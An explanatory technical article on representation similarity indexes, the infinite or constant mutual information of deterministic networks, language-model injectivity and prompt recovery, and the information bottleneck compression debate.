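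At this width, all the canonical correlations in the sample equal 1, and the Gaussian formula gives infinite mutual information even if the activations are random numbers. Narrower layers also produce spurious information. With 500 random Gaussian neurons and 1,001 inputs, an unrelated variable has an average squared canonical correlation of 0.5 with the layer, so the formula would give about half a bit. Using more inputs fixes this, because the error comes from the limited sample and not from the underlying distribution.

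Kornblith and colleagues' other objection would hold even with unlimited data. A measure that is invariant to all invertible linear maps ignores the scale of each direction, so a direction in which activations barely vary counts as much as one in which they vary widely. They argue that scale matters because gradient descent, the usual training method, learns first along the directions of greatest variance, at least in linear models. They also note that networks trained from different starting weights develop similar high-variance directions, and that distances between activations have proved useful in tasks such as transferring the style of one image to another.

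*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds the example of batch normalisation, which rescales neurons during training. This rescaling is an invertible linear map, but it changes how the network behaves, so it is unclear whether a similarity index should ignore it.

Kornblith and colleagues prefer an index that ignores only rotations, reflections and a uniform change of scale. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts by subtracting each neuron's mean. For each layer, it then takes the dot product between the activations for every pair of inputs, which gives a table of how similar the layer makes each pair. The index is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when one treats each as a long vector. In its linear form, it equals

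CKA(X,Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the brightness and contrast neurons, CKA between the original and the rotated activations is 1. Between the original activations and those stretched before the rotation, it is 0.71. All canonical correlations are 1 in both comparisons.

To test the indexes, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer architecture but different starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted how often the two layers were in the same position. They repeated the test with ten Transformers trained to translate English into German, measuring activations at four points within each of the encoder's 12 sublayers.

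| Index | Correct matches, image networks | Correct matches, Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6 per cent | 87.8 to 95.3 per cent |
| Linear regression | 45.4 per cent | 36.9 to 83.7 per cent |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 per cent | 73.6 to 95.6 per cent |

CKA does much better on the image networks, but the theorem probably doesn't explain the gap on its own. The widest layers of these networks have about 16,000 neurons, far fewer than the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images used in the comparison. Giving equal weight to many low-variance directions is a likelier cause, perhaps together with the milder effects of a limited sample.

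For the Transformers, the canonical correlation index did better than linear CKA at three of the four points. The test used 75,804 word tokens, far more than the number of neurons in a layer. CKA did reveal a regular difference in scale between two kinds of sublayer that canonical correlations cannot detect. The test also assumes that layers in the same position should be the most similar, which is plausible for identical networks.

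The two approaches can lead to the same conclusion. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, using both CKA and a version of canonical correlation analysis restricted to high-variance directions. The networks clustered by architecture with either index.

Kornblith and colleagues wrote that "we believe mutual information is not useful" for comparing representations. Invertible maps don't change mutual information, whether they are linear or nonlinear, so in a network whose layers are all invertible, any two layers share the full entropy of the input. Mutual information would then be the same between neighbouring layers as between the first and the last.

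In a more recent reply, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) treat the choice of invariance as a choice of decoder. They define similarity by the information that a specified family of predictors can extract. Two layers may count as different when the predictors can only rotate the activations, but as identical when they can apply any function. They report that CKA and related indexes behave empirically as estimators of this usable information under particular constraints. On this account, a fully invariant measure is right for asking what an unlimited decoder could recover from a layer. Asking what the network's next layer can easily extract requires a narrower family of predictors, and the researcher has to justify that choice separately.

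## Why is the information about the input infinite or constant in a deterministic network?

In a deterministic network, the input X determines the activation T, so the mutual information I(X;T) equals the Shannon entropy of T. That entropy is infinite if T varies continuously. If the inputs are discrete and each has its own activation, it equals the entropy of the input, H(X). In both cases, the value doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

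### Continuous inputs

If a neuron's activation T varies continuously with a continuous input X, and we record T in bins of width Δ, the input determines the bin. The information the bin carries about X is therefore the entropy of the bin label, about h(T) − log Δ, which grows without bound as Δ shrinks. By the data-processing inequality, the exact activation carries at least as much information as the bin, so I(X;T) is infinite.

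In the formula h(T) − h(T|X), the second term makes the information infinite when h(T) is finite. Given X, the activation has only one possible value, and as a distribution narrows to a single point, its differential entropy falls to −∞.

Even a small continuous variation in a neuron's output makes its information about the input infinite. A neuron that copies the brightness of an image carries infinite information about the image, and so does one that multiplies the brightness by 0.001. Neurons that take only discrete values are exceptions. A threshold unit, for example, outputs 0 or 1 and so carries at most 1 bit. ReLU neurons often output zero, but one that is on for just 1 per cent of inputs, and varies continuously there, still carries infinite information.

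### Discrete inputs

Text and digital images are discrete, and any dataset is finite. If the map from inputs to activations is injective, meaning that different inputs always produce different activations, then the activation identifies the input, so H(X|T) = 0 and I(X;T) = H(X). For 50,000 different, equally likely images, I(X;T) is 15.6 bits at every injective layer before, during and after training, and doubling the number of images adds one bit.

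On a finite dataset, even a very narrow layer can be injective. A single tanh neuron with weights w gives two images x and x′ the same activation only if w·(x − x′) = 0. The weights that satisfy this equation form a flat slice through the space of possible weights, and the slice has zero volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has zero area. There is one slice for each of the roughly 1.25 billion pairs of images, but their total volume is still zero, so weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution lie on none of them with probability one. The single neuron therefore carries 15.6 bits about the input, the same as a layer of a thousand neurons.

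A few collisions would barely reduce the information. If a layer gave just two of the 50,000 images the same activation, the information would fall by 0.00004 bits.

### When ReLU units merge inputs

Two inputs that both turn a ReLU neuron off get the same output, zero. This happens across a region of possible weights with nonzero volume, so random weights can easily land there. Suppose a ReLU neuron is off for half of the 50,000 images and gives each of the others its own value. It then carries 8.3 bits of information about the input, and different weights could give a different number.

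A layer of several ReLU neurons is less likely than a single neuron to give two inputs the same output. If a neuron is on for at least one of the inputs, its two outputs are equal only on a set of weights with zero volume, so a layer with random weights merges the inputs only if every neuron is off for both. A neuron with symmetric random weights and no bias is off for a given input half the time, so the chance that a layer of 100 independent neurons merges two inputs is at most 2^−100. Trained neurons aren't independent, and a layer can lose a lot of information if it is narrow or most of its neurons have stopped responding. But a wide ReLU layer will probably be injective on an ordinary dataset.

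ReLU layers can be injective on all real inputs. For example, if two neurons receive z and −z, they output max(z, 0) and max(−z, 0), and the first output minus the second is z.

### The proof for language models

Most large language models are decoder-only transformers, in which a mechanism called attention passes information only from earlier tokens (words or word fragments) to later ones. The model predicts the next token from the last-token state, the final layer's vector at the last position. This vector has the same number of dimensions however long the prompt is, so one might expect some long prompts to produce the same vector.

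*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, with probability one no two different prompts produce the same last-token state. The proof extends the argument about slices of weight space from a single neuron to a whole transformer.

It relies on a transformer usually being a real-analytic function of its weights, meaning that near any point a convergent power series gives its exact value. The exponentials in attention, the normalisation steps and common nonlinear functions such as GELU are all real-analytic, and so are sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions. ReLU is not real-analytic because it has a kink at zero.

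Now fix two different prompts, s and s′, and let r(s;θ) be the last-token state for s when the weights are θ. The squared distance between the two states,

d(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖²,

is also real-analytic in θ. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume, which mathematicians call a measure-zero set. A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts is therefore enough to rule out the first possibility. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by hand:

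- If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, they switch off attention and the other processing, so that the last-token state is just the vector for the token plus the vector for its position. They then choose different vectors for the two prompts.
- If the prompts differ only earlier, they set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first place where the prompts differ, and copies information about the token there.

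The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts. The set of weights that make at least one pair collide therefore still has zero volume, and random initial weights avoid it with probability one.

Training could in principle undo this by moving many different starting points into the collision set. One step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. To squash a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume, the step would have to flatten it, which requires the determinant of the step's derivative matrix to be zero throughout a region of positive volume. But this determinant is real-analytic as well, so again one counterexample suffices. When all weights are zero, the eigenvalues that Nikolaou and colleagues compute give a determinant of

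(1 − η²a²)^k,

where k is the length of the token vectors and a is the distance between the uniform distribution over tokens and the training target. Since a is below 1, the determinant is positive for any step size below 1. Almost everywhere, then, a training step can stretch or bend the distribution of weights but cannot flatten it. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

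By the theorem, random initial weights followed by ordinary training will not produce collisions. Collisions are possible with other weights. For example, if two tokens have exactly the same vector, exchanging them never changes the state.

For any distribution over prompts, the last-token state then carries the full H(X) and, by the same argument, all the information the prompt contains about any concept. This is true even of an untrained model with random weights.

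The assumptions are mostly mild. Each layer needs at least one attention head, and token vectors need at least four coordinates. Nikolaou and colleagues found real-analytic nonlinearities in all 18 well-known models they surveyed. The training assumptions are further from practice. The proof covers plain gradient descent with a cross-entropy loss, on the full dataset or on batches chosen in any way, but developers usually train large models with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The proof also assumes a learned vector for each position, whereas Llama and Mistral models encode position by rotating vectors inside attention. Similar arguments may well work for these variants, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover them. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers.

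### Searching for collisions

To test whether trained models behave this way, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and a mixed text collection. They compared the last-token states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and counted a collision if every coordinate agreed to within roughly one part in 100,000. They found no collisions in any model or layer. The table shows the smallest distance between any two states for four of the models.

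| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

If the 100,000 prompts are all different and equally likely, the state at each of these layers carries log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits. The distances grow with depth while the information stays constant. This growth doesn't necessarily mean that deeper layers separate prompts better, since activations in these models also tend to get larger with depth. The exact values may also be unreliable, because elsewhere the paper gives 1.274 for Llama's last layer.

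The closest pairs the team inspected were nearly identical pieces of code, often differing only in line breaks at the end. The team also built prompts that should lead to the same next token by putting 10,000 different passages before an unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, where the next word is "dog". In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were still 6.2 apart.

A more exhaustive test started from the ten prompts whose states were closest together. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, the team added every token in the vocabulary to each prompt, compared the results, and again found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model, but this figure seems to fit only Gemma. Comparing all continuations of the same prompt gives 343.6 billion pairs across the ten prompts for Gemma, which has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, but 12.6 billion for GPT-2, which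 has 50,257. If that is how they counted, each pair differed only in its last token, so the test covered a narrower range of inputs than the theorem does.

A search of this kind can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. But an information measurement on a particular dataset depends only on the prompts in that dataset, and the search can cover all of them.

### Recovering prompts from hidden states

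Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from a layer's hidden states (one vector per token). The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token and finds the second in the same way, and so on. SIPIT needs at most as many trials as the prompt length times the vocabulary size. In practice it needs far fewer, because it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

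On 100 GPT-2 Small prompts of 20 tokens each, a tenth of them random sequences, SIPIT recovered every token. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried tokens in random order.

SIPIT used the states at all 20 positions, and at each step it had to distinguish only the possible next tokens after a known beginning. Recovering a prompt from the last-token state alone would require searching over entire prompts, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that to future work. The experiment therefore supports injectivity for the full set of states in a layer, but it doesn't directly test the stronger claim about the last-token state.

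In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried a different search on GPT-2 Small, also using the last layer's states at every position. For each position, they adjusted a continuous vector by gradient descent until the model's predicted state approached the observed one, then tested the nearest real tokens as candidates, one at a time. With up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, they recovered 66.9 per cent of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, they recovered 97.5 per cent of 200 prompts. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts in their comparison and was at least 27 times faster.

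After choosing a token, Słowikowski and Majewski ran it through the model and measured how far the resulting state was from the observed one. For correct prompts, the accumulated error stayed around 10^−11. After a wrong token it jumped, and by the end of the prompt it was about ten orders of magnitude larger. So the states did rule out the wrong tokens, and the failures came from the search. Most of the errors involved common function words, whose vectors lie close to many others.

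### What finite precision changes

Computers store activations with a limited number of digits, so T can take only finitely many values and I(X;T) is finite in practice. A neuron stored in 16 bits carries at most 16 bits of information, but this limit comes from the number format. If the input is recorded much more finely than the activation, each extra binary digit in the activation adds about one bit per neuron. The last digit counts as much as the first, even if it has no noticeable effect on the network's behaviour.

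Rounding can also break injectivity. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh of any number above about 9 rounds to exactly 1, so a saturated tanh neuron gives the same output for inputs that it would separate in exact arithmetic.

For language models, counting shows that some different prompts must share a state. The last-token state of GPT-2 Small has 768 coordinates, which allow 2^12,288 different states at 16 bits each. Each token is one of 50,257 and takes about 15.6 bits to specify, so there are more possible 787-token prompts than states. The model accepts prompts of up to 1,024 tokens, so the map from prompts to last-token states cannot be injective at this precision. At 32 bits per coordinate, there are enough states for every prompt to have its own, but two prompts could still share one.

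However, almost all of those prompts are random strings that nobody would type, and the count doesn't imply that any two texts in a real dataset produce the same stored state. As long as the stored states in a dataset are all different, I(X;T) is still exactly H(X). Finite precision therefore makes the information finite, but it usually remains constant.

Nikolaou and colleagues also rounded the weights of three models to 4 or 8 bits, which puts the models outside the theorem, and again found no collisions among last-token states. They write that rounding more than doubled the smallest distance between states, but with 4-bit weights this is true only of Phi-4-mini-instruct, where it rose from 8.8 to 18.4. For Mistral it rose from 1.1 to 1.7.

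### Renormalised mutual information

One response to the degeneracy is to ignore small differences between activations by binning the activations or adding noise to them. Another is to subtract the part of the information that becomes infinite. *Renormalized Mutual Information for Artificial Scientific Discovery* (Sarra, Aiello and Marquardt, 2020) does this for a smooth function T = f(X) that turns N continuous inputs into K outputs.

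They first add a little Gaussian noise of standard deviation ε to every input. For small ε, the function is nearly linear around each input x, so given x the output is approximately Gaussian with covariance ε²J(x)J(x)ᵀ, where J(x) is the K × N matrix of partial derivatives of f. The conditional entropy is then

h(T|X) ≈ average of log √det(J(X)J(X)ᵀ) + (K/2) log (2πeε²).

Only the last term diverges as ε shrinks, and it is the same for every function with K outputs. Dropping it gives the renormalised mutual information:

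Ĩ(X;T) = h(T) − average of log √det(J(X)J(X)ᵀ).

For a single neuron, the square root is the length of the gradient, which measures how strongly the neuron responds to small changes in the input. Suppose the inputs are brightness and contrast, independent Gaussian variables with standard deviations 1 and 0.1, and one neuron copies each. Ĩ is 2.05 bits for the brightness neuron and −1.27 bits for the contrast neuron. Multiplying the contrast neuron's output by ten raises its differential entropy to 2.05 bits, but the gradient term also grows by 3.32 bits, so Ĩ stays at −1.27 bits. Any other smooth invertible change to the output also leaves Ĩ unchanged.

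The result still depends on the coordinates of the input. If contrast is recorded in units a hundred times smaller, its standard deviation becomes 10, and the contrast neuron scores 5.37 bits, more than the brightness neuron. Sarra and colleagues treat this as a choice about how precisely one can measure each input. In their general formula, a matrix Σ(x) describes the noise at each input, and J(x)Σ(x)J(x)ᵀ replaces J(x)J(x)ᵀ. The choice may be natural in physics, where instruments have known errors, but it is much less obvious for the pixels of an image.

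As a demonstration, they trained a network to compress noisy signals of 100 values into a single number with the highest possible Ĩ. Each signal contained a bump at a random position. The number ordered the signals by the bump's position, and a second network predicted the position from it more accurately than from any alternative they tried.

They suggest using Ĩ to study the layers of a neural network, but their examples have at most two outputs, and several obstacles stand in the way:

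- The term they drop is proportional to K, so the values for layers of different widths are not comparable.
- If a layer has more neurons than the input has dimensions, the determinant is zero and the formula breaks down. It also breaks down for a single ReLU neuron, whose gradient is zero whenever it is off.
- If f is invertible, Ĩ equals h(X), the differential entropy of the input. The measure is then the same at every layer of an invertible network, so the constant returns.
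- Prompts are made of separate tokens, so there are no small changes to the input and no derivatives.

The result is also hard to interpret as an amount of information, because it can be negative and is −∞ instead of zero for a neuron that never changes.

### Treating the weights as random

Another approach is to treat the network's weights, W, as uncertain. Training starts from random weights and often uses random batches, so one can regard a trained network as one draw from a distribution of networks. If the draw is unknown, the input no longer determines the activation, and I(X;T) can be finite and depend on training.

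Suppose X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the activation is T = WX, and W is Gaussian with mean 0. Someone who knows W can work out X from T, so the activation carries 1 bit. For someone who doesn't know W, the activation has the same Gaussian distribution whether X is 1 or −1, and it carries nothing. In general, for an input chosen independently of the weights,

I(X;T) ≤ I(X;T|W),

where the right-hand side is the information available to someone who knows the weights.

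This is a drawback for interpretability research, which usually studies one network with known weights. The network's later layers were also trained to work with those specific weights. Averaging over networks answers other questions, such as what someone who doesn't know the weights could learn from an activation, or what a training method tends to preserve from one run to the next.

The mutual information also depends on how uncertain the weights are. If X is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and W is Gaussian with mean 1, the activation carries about 4.2 bits of information about X when the standard deviation of W is 0.1, and 7.6 bits when it is 0.01. As W becomes certain, the information grows without limit. Conditioning on the exact outputs of a trained network for many inputs can have the same effect, because it may leave very little uncertainty in the weights.

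One choice is a Boltzmann distribution, which gives weights w a probability proportional to exp(−L(w)/τ), where L is the loss. The temperature τ, which someone has to choose, controls how far the weights may differ from the best ones, so it sets a resolution much as a bin width does. One could instead use the distribution that stochastic gradient descent produces, but in the very wide networks where theorists can calculate both, the two give different results.

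## What do estimates made by binning or adding noise measure?

Binning and added noise both blur the activations, so their information about the input becomes finite and can change as a network learns. The estimates measure roughly how many inputs an observer could distinguish by their activations at a chosen resolution, so they depend on how large the activations are and how tightly they cluster.

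### Two ways to blur an activation

To bin a layer, an analyst runs N inputs through the network, replaces each activation with the list of bins its coordinates fall in, and counts how often each list occurs. Because the input determines the list, the estimate is the entropy of those frequencies:

I(X; binned T) = H(binned T).

The estimated information about a label Y is H(binned T) − H(binned T|Y).

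For N inputs, the estimate of I(X;T) cannot exceed log N, which it reaches when every input has its own list of bins. It also cannot exceed d log m for d neurons with m bins each. With 30 bins, the estimate for one neuron is at most 4.9 bits, whatever the inputs. The estimate can therefore be lower for a narrow layer than for a wider layer after it, although the exact information cannot rise with depth. Geiger's (2020) review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, cites a network where this happened throughout training, with a layer of 2 neurons followed by a layer of 12.

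The other method adds independent Gaussian noise Z, with standard deviation σ, to every coordinate. For someone who knows the input, only the noise is uncertain, so

I(X;T+Z) = h(T+Z) − h(Z).

For a dataset of N equally likely inputs, the density of T + Z consists of N Gaussian bumps, one centred on each activation. If the bumps are far apart compared with σ, the estimate is log N. If they form k tight, well-separated groups of equal size, the estimate is log k. No simple formula gives the entropy of this density, so analysts either average −log density over random draws or compute bounds from the distances between activations.

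The noise level sets a resolution, as a bin width does. Suppose a neuron's activation is Gaussian with variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.01. The estimate is then

½ log₂ (1 + 1/0.01) = 3.33 bits.

Multiplying the activation by 10 raises its variance to 100. With the same noise, the estimate becomes ½ log₂ (1 + 100/0.01), or 6.64 bits. Dividing the next layer's weights on this neuron by 10 cancels the scaling, so the network without noise still computes the same function.

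Bins behave the same way. With bins 0.41 wide, the estimate is about 3.3 bits for the original activation and about 6.6 bits for the larger one. In general, if a neuron's activations are smoothly distributed, adding weak noise with standard deviation σ gives about the same estimate as using bins of width √(2πe) σ ≈ 4.1σ.

### Linear maps at a fixed resolution

Exact mutual information is unchanged by every invertible linear map, but blurred estimates keep only part of this invariance.

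| Resolution | Linear maps that leave the estimate unchanged |
|---|---|
| Equal-width bins, the same for every neuron | Reordering neurons, and flipping signs if the bins are symmetric about zero |
| Equal-width bins that span each neuron's own range | The same maps, and rescaling each neuron separately |
| Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction | Rotations and reflections |
| Gaussian noise with a covariance proportional to that of the activations | Every invertible linear map |

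Rotations affect binned estimates because the bins are aligned with the axes. Suppose two neurons produce four equally likely activations at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an analyst records only whether each coordinate is positive. All four corners get different records, so the estimate is 2 bits. A 45-degree rotation puts the corners on the axes. Two of them then have no positive coordinate and share a record, so the estimate falls to 1.5 bits. Adding weak noise of equal strength in every direction, instead of binning, gives 2 bits in both cases because a rotation preserves the distances between activations.

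The noise in the last row of the table adapts completely to the activations, so the estimate ignores all differences in variance. For example, if the activations of d neurons are jointly Gaussian and the noise covariance is 0.01 times theirs, the estimate is 3.33d bits, whatever the network has learned. In a non-Gaussian layer, the estimate can still detect clusters.

### The information plane

These estimates became prominent in a debate about why neural networks generalise, meaning that they perform well on inputs they weren't trained on. The debate started from the information bottleneck, a method that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999. It looks for a representation T of the input that minimises

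I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where β sets how much information about the label is worth. An ideal representation keeps everything the input reveals about the label and as little else as possible.

In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed studying the layers of a network in the information plane, a plot with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. Each layer is a point that moves during training.

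Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, plotted these paths for small networks. The inputs were all 4,096 strings of 12 binary digits, split evenly between two labels, so a layer could carry at most 12 bits about the input and 1 bit about the label. The hidden layers had 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 tanh neurons. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1.

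The plots showed a short fitting phase, in which the estimated information about the label rose quickly, followed by a much longer compression phase, in which the estimated information about the input slowly fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a random batch of examples at each step. They also connected compression to good generalisation, arguing that the network first learns the labels and then discards irrelevant details of the inputs.

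### Compression and the size of the weights

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the two phases with tanh neurons in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019). When they replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers and divided the range of activations that occurred during training into 100 bins, the estimated information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST digits, where they estimated information by adding noise instead of binning.

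They explained the contrast with a single neuron that multiplies a Gaussian input by a weight and applies tanh or ReLU. An analyst then bins the output. The table applies their model to an input with standard deviation 1 and bins 1/15 wide (30 bins between −1 and 1). The values are in bits.

| Weight | tanh neuron | ReLU neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
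| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

With a small weight, the activations fall into a few bins near zero. At a weight of 1, the tanh outputs are spread almost evenly over all 30 bins. Larger weights push nearly all of them into the bins next to −1 and 1, and the estimate approaches 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its activations spread into more bins as the weight grows. The exact mutual information is infinite in every cell of the table. A tanh network that starts with small weights and ends with large ones can therefore show both phases, even if no neuron discards any information.

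Saxe and colleagues also tested the proposed cause of compression and its proposed benefit:

- Computing each update from the full dataset, with no random batches, produced comparable compression.
- Deep linear networks did not compress, whether they generalised well or overfitted, meaning that they learned peculiarities of the training examples that don't hold for new inputs.
- When some input dimensions were irrelevant to the task, a network lost information about them while it was learning the task, even though its total information about the input rose.

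The last result distinguishes two meanings of compression. A network can become less sensitive to irrelevant details without the estimated information about the whole input falling.

The dispute continued in the public reviews of the 2018 paper. According to *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics had estimated mutual information incorrectly, and presented a ReLU network that went through both phases. Saxe and colleagues repeated their analysis with two other estimators and still found no compression with ReLU.

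One possible problem was that a single range of bins covered every layer of the ReLU network throughout training. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the largest activation could differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs (passes through the training data). At times, an entire layer could fall into the lowest bin. They instead chose new bins for each layer and epoch so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values. In a second method, they scaled the added noise to the layer's largest activation.

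These adaptive estimates varied across 50 ReLU networks with different starting weights. Some networks compressed first and then fitted, some only fitted, and in some the hidden layers did neither. On average, the curves were almost flat. A penalty on large weights produced clear compression. Compression can therefore appear without saturation, the crowding of tanh outputs near −1 and 1.

The adaptive bins remove the effect of a layer's overall scale but, as Geiger notes, they are narrower where activations are crowded. If activations move closer together, the bins can shrink with them, so a change in the estimate no longer has a simple geometric meaning.

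### Noise inside the network

The bins and noise in these studies exist only in the analysis and have no effect on what the network computes. Goldfeld and colleagues put noise into the network itself. The output of each hidden layer is

T_ℓ = f_ℓ(T_ℓ₋₁) + Z_ℓ,

where f_ℓ is the layer's usual function and Z_ℓ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation β in every coordinate. The next layer receives the noisy vector, both in training and in use. Mutual information with the input is then finite, depends on the weights and obeys the data-processing inequality.

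Calculating it is still hard, because noise from earlier layers passes through nonlinear functions. But the noise that a layer adds last is Gaussian with a known strength, and the estimator uses this fact:

1. Run many inputs through the network and record the layer's output just before it adds its own noise.
2. Place a Gaussian bump with standard deviation β on each recorded value. The entropy of this mixture estimates h(T).
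3. Run a single input x through the network many times. The recorded values now differ only because of noise in earlier layers, and the entropy of their mixture estimates h(T|X = x).
4. Repeat the third step for every input in the sample, average the results and subtract the average from the estimate of h(T).

For a layer of d neurons whose outputs lie between −1 and 1 before the noise, Goldfeld and colleagues prove that with n inputs, and n runs of each, the expected error is at most

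(8c^d + d log(1 + 1/β²)) / (4√n),

where c is a constant. The first term grows exponentially with the number of neurons. They also cite a theorem that any good estimator of these entropies needs exponentially many samples.

In their main experiment, the bound required 4 billion samples to guarantee an error of about 0.8 nats. They used 4 million because more samples did not change the results. The bound is proportional to 1/√n, so with a thousandth of the samples it rises to about 25 nats, three times the largest possible mutual information for 4,096 inputs (8.3 nats). The theorem therefore guarantees nothing useful at that sample size, and the evidence that their curves are accurate is that the estimates stayed stable with more samples.

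### What the curves track

A small example from Goldfeld and colleagues shows why the information falls. A noisy tanh neuron receives one of four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 or 3, and has to separate 3 from the rest. If the noise is weak, the output distinguishes all four inputs and carries 2 bits. As the weight grows, the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 move towards −1 and merge. The information drops to 1.5 bits when two have merged and to 0.81 bits, the entropy of the label, when all three have. With stronger noise, these three outputs are never distinguishable, so the information only rises, as they separate from the fourth. Whether compression appears can therefore depend on the noise level.

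In the network from the 2017 study, with internal noise of β = 0.005, the information about the input also fell when activations from the same class clustered together. Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the network with a constraint that kept the rows of each weight matrix close to perpendicular and of unit length. This stopped most neurons from saturating, and both the clusters and the compression disappeared. Test accuracy was 98 per cent, compared with 97 per cent without the constraint. In the unconstrained network, the loss on test data began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while two of the layers were still compressing.

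They also binned the activations of the noisy networks, with bins ten times as wide as β. The binned entropy had different values from the mutual information but rose and fell with it. In the original network without noise, the curves depended heavily on bin width. As the bins shrank, the curves approached ln 4096 (about 8.3 nats), the constant value that theory predicts. The binned curves of 2017 therefore tracked the clustering of activations.

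Binning can also fail to detect clusters in wide layers. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST and divided each neuron's range into only two bins. For 10,000 images, the binned entropy stayed close to its maximum of 9.2 nats in every layer and at every epoch. A layer of 128 neurons has 2^128 possible lists of bins, so almost every image had a different list. Clustering did show up in other measurements. In the later layers, images of the same digit became closer together than images of different digits, and in the third layer, the binned entropy of most individual neurons fell during training.

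Dropout adds noise to a network to reduce overfitting. Its most common form switches off neurons at random during training. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) prove in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* that this form does not make I(X;T) finite when the inputs are continuous. If each of 128 neurons stays on with probability 0.8, all of them stay on about 4 times in ten trillion. When they do, the activation carries infinite information, which makes the average infinite too.

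The information is finite, under mild conditions, if dropout instead multiplies each activation by a continuous random number, such as a Gaussian with mean 1. Because the noise grows with the activation, rescaling individual neurons doesn't change the mutual information. Adilova and colleagues estimated it for several image classifiers with this kind of dropout, including one with 99 per cent accuracy on MNIST and one with 94 per cent on CIFAR-10. Their estimates showed compression in all these networks, while binned estimates showed none. The researchers could not determine whether multiplicative noise reveals a kind of compression unrelated to clustering or whether they had too few samples for binning. Their results apply mainly to training, since engineers usually switch dropout off when a network is in use.

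### Exact values in quantised networks

Engineers often make networks run faster by quantising them, which restricts activations and weights to a small set of values. An activation then has finitely many states, and counting how often each occurs gives the mutual information exactly for a given dataset. Lorenzen and colleagues used this to repeat the disputed experiments without estimation error. They trained the same small network on the same 4,096 inputs with 8-bit activations, so each neuron had at most 256 values. The network rounded its activations during training as well, and later layers received only the rounded values.

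They trained 50 networks of each type and averaged the results. Accuracy was similar to that of ordinary networks.

| Layer | tanh network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | Compression | Compression |
| Last hidden layer | Compression | No compression |
| Earlier hidden layers | Almost constant | No or very little compression |

These results partly support both sides, because compression in the tanh network can occur without any error from binning but is not a general feature of training. When Lorenzen and colleagues binned the activations of ordinary networks with 30, 100 and 256 bins, the mutual information estimates rose with the number of bins. With 30 bins, the ReLU estimates violated the data-processing inequality.

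The exact values still depend on the number of bits. With 32 bits per activation, the networks lost almost no information between layers. With 4 bits, they lost much more, and the plots resembled those from ordinary binning. The 4-bit networks also fitted the data less well. Lorenzen and colleagues infer that coarse binning discards distinctions that an ordinary network needs.

On MNIST, compression appeared only when all the information was forced through a layer of two neurons, which limited accuracy to about 90 per cent. Networks with wider layers exceeded 95 per cent, but their hidden layers carried nearly the maximum information about the input throughout training, even with 8-bit activations. Exact calculation solves the estimation problem, but for the more accurate networks the result is nearly the same constant that the theory of deterministic networks gives.

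### Does compression explain generalisation?

Geiger compared 20 sets of experiments on the information plane. Six found compression, five did not and nine had mixed results. The experiments used different networks, datasets and estimators, so these counts don't measure how common compression is. Geiger argues that results from different estimators cannot contradict each other, because the estimators measure different things even though the plots have the same axis labels.

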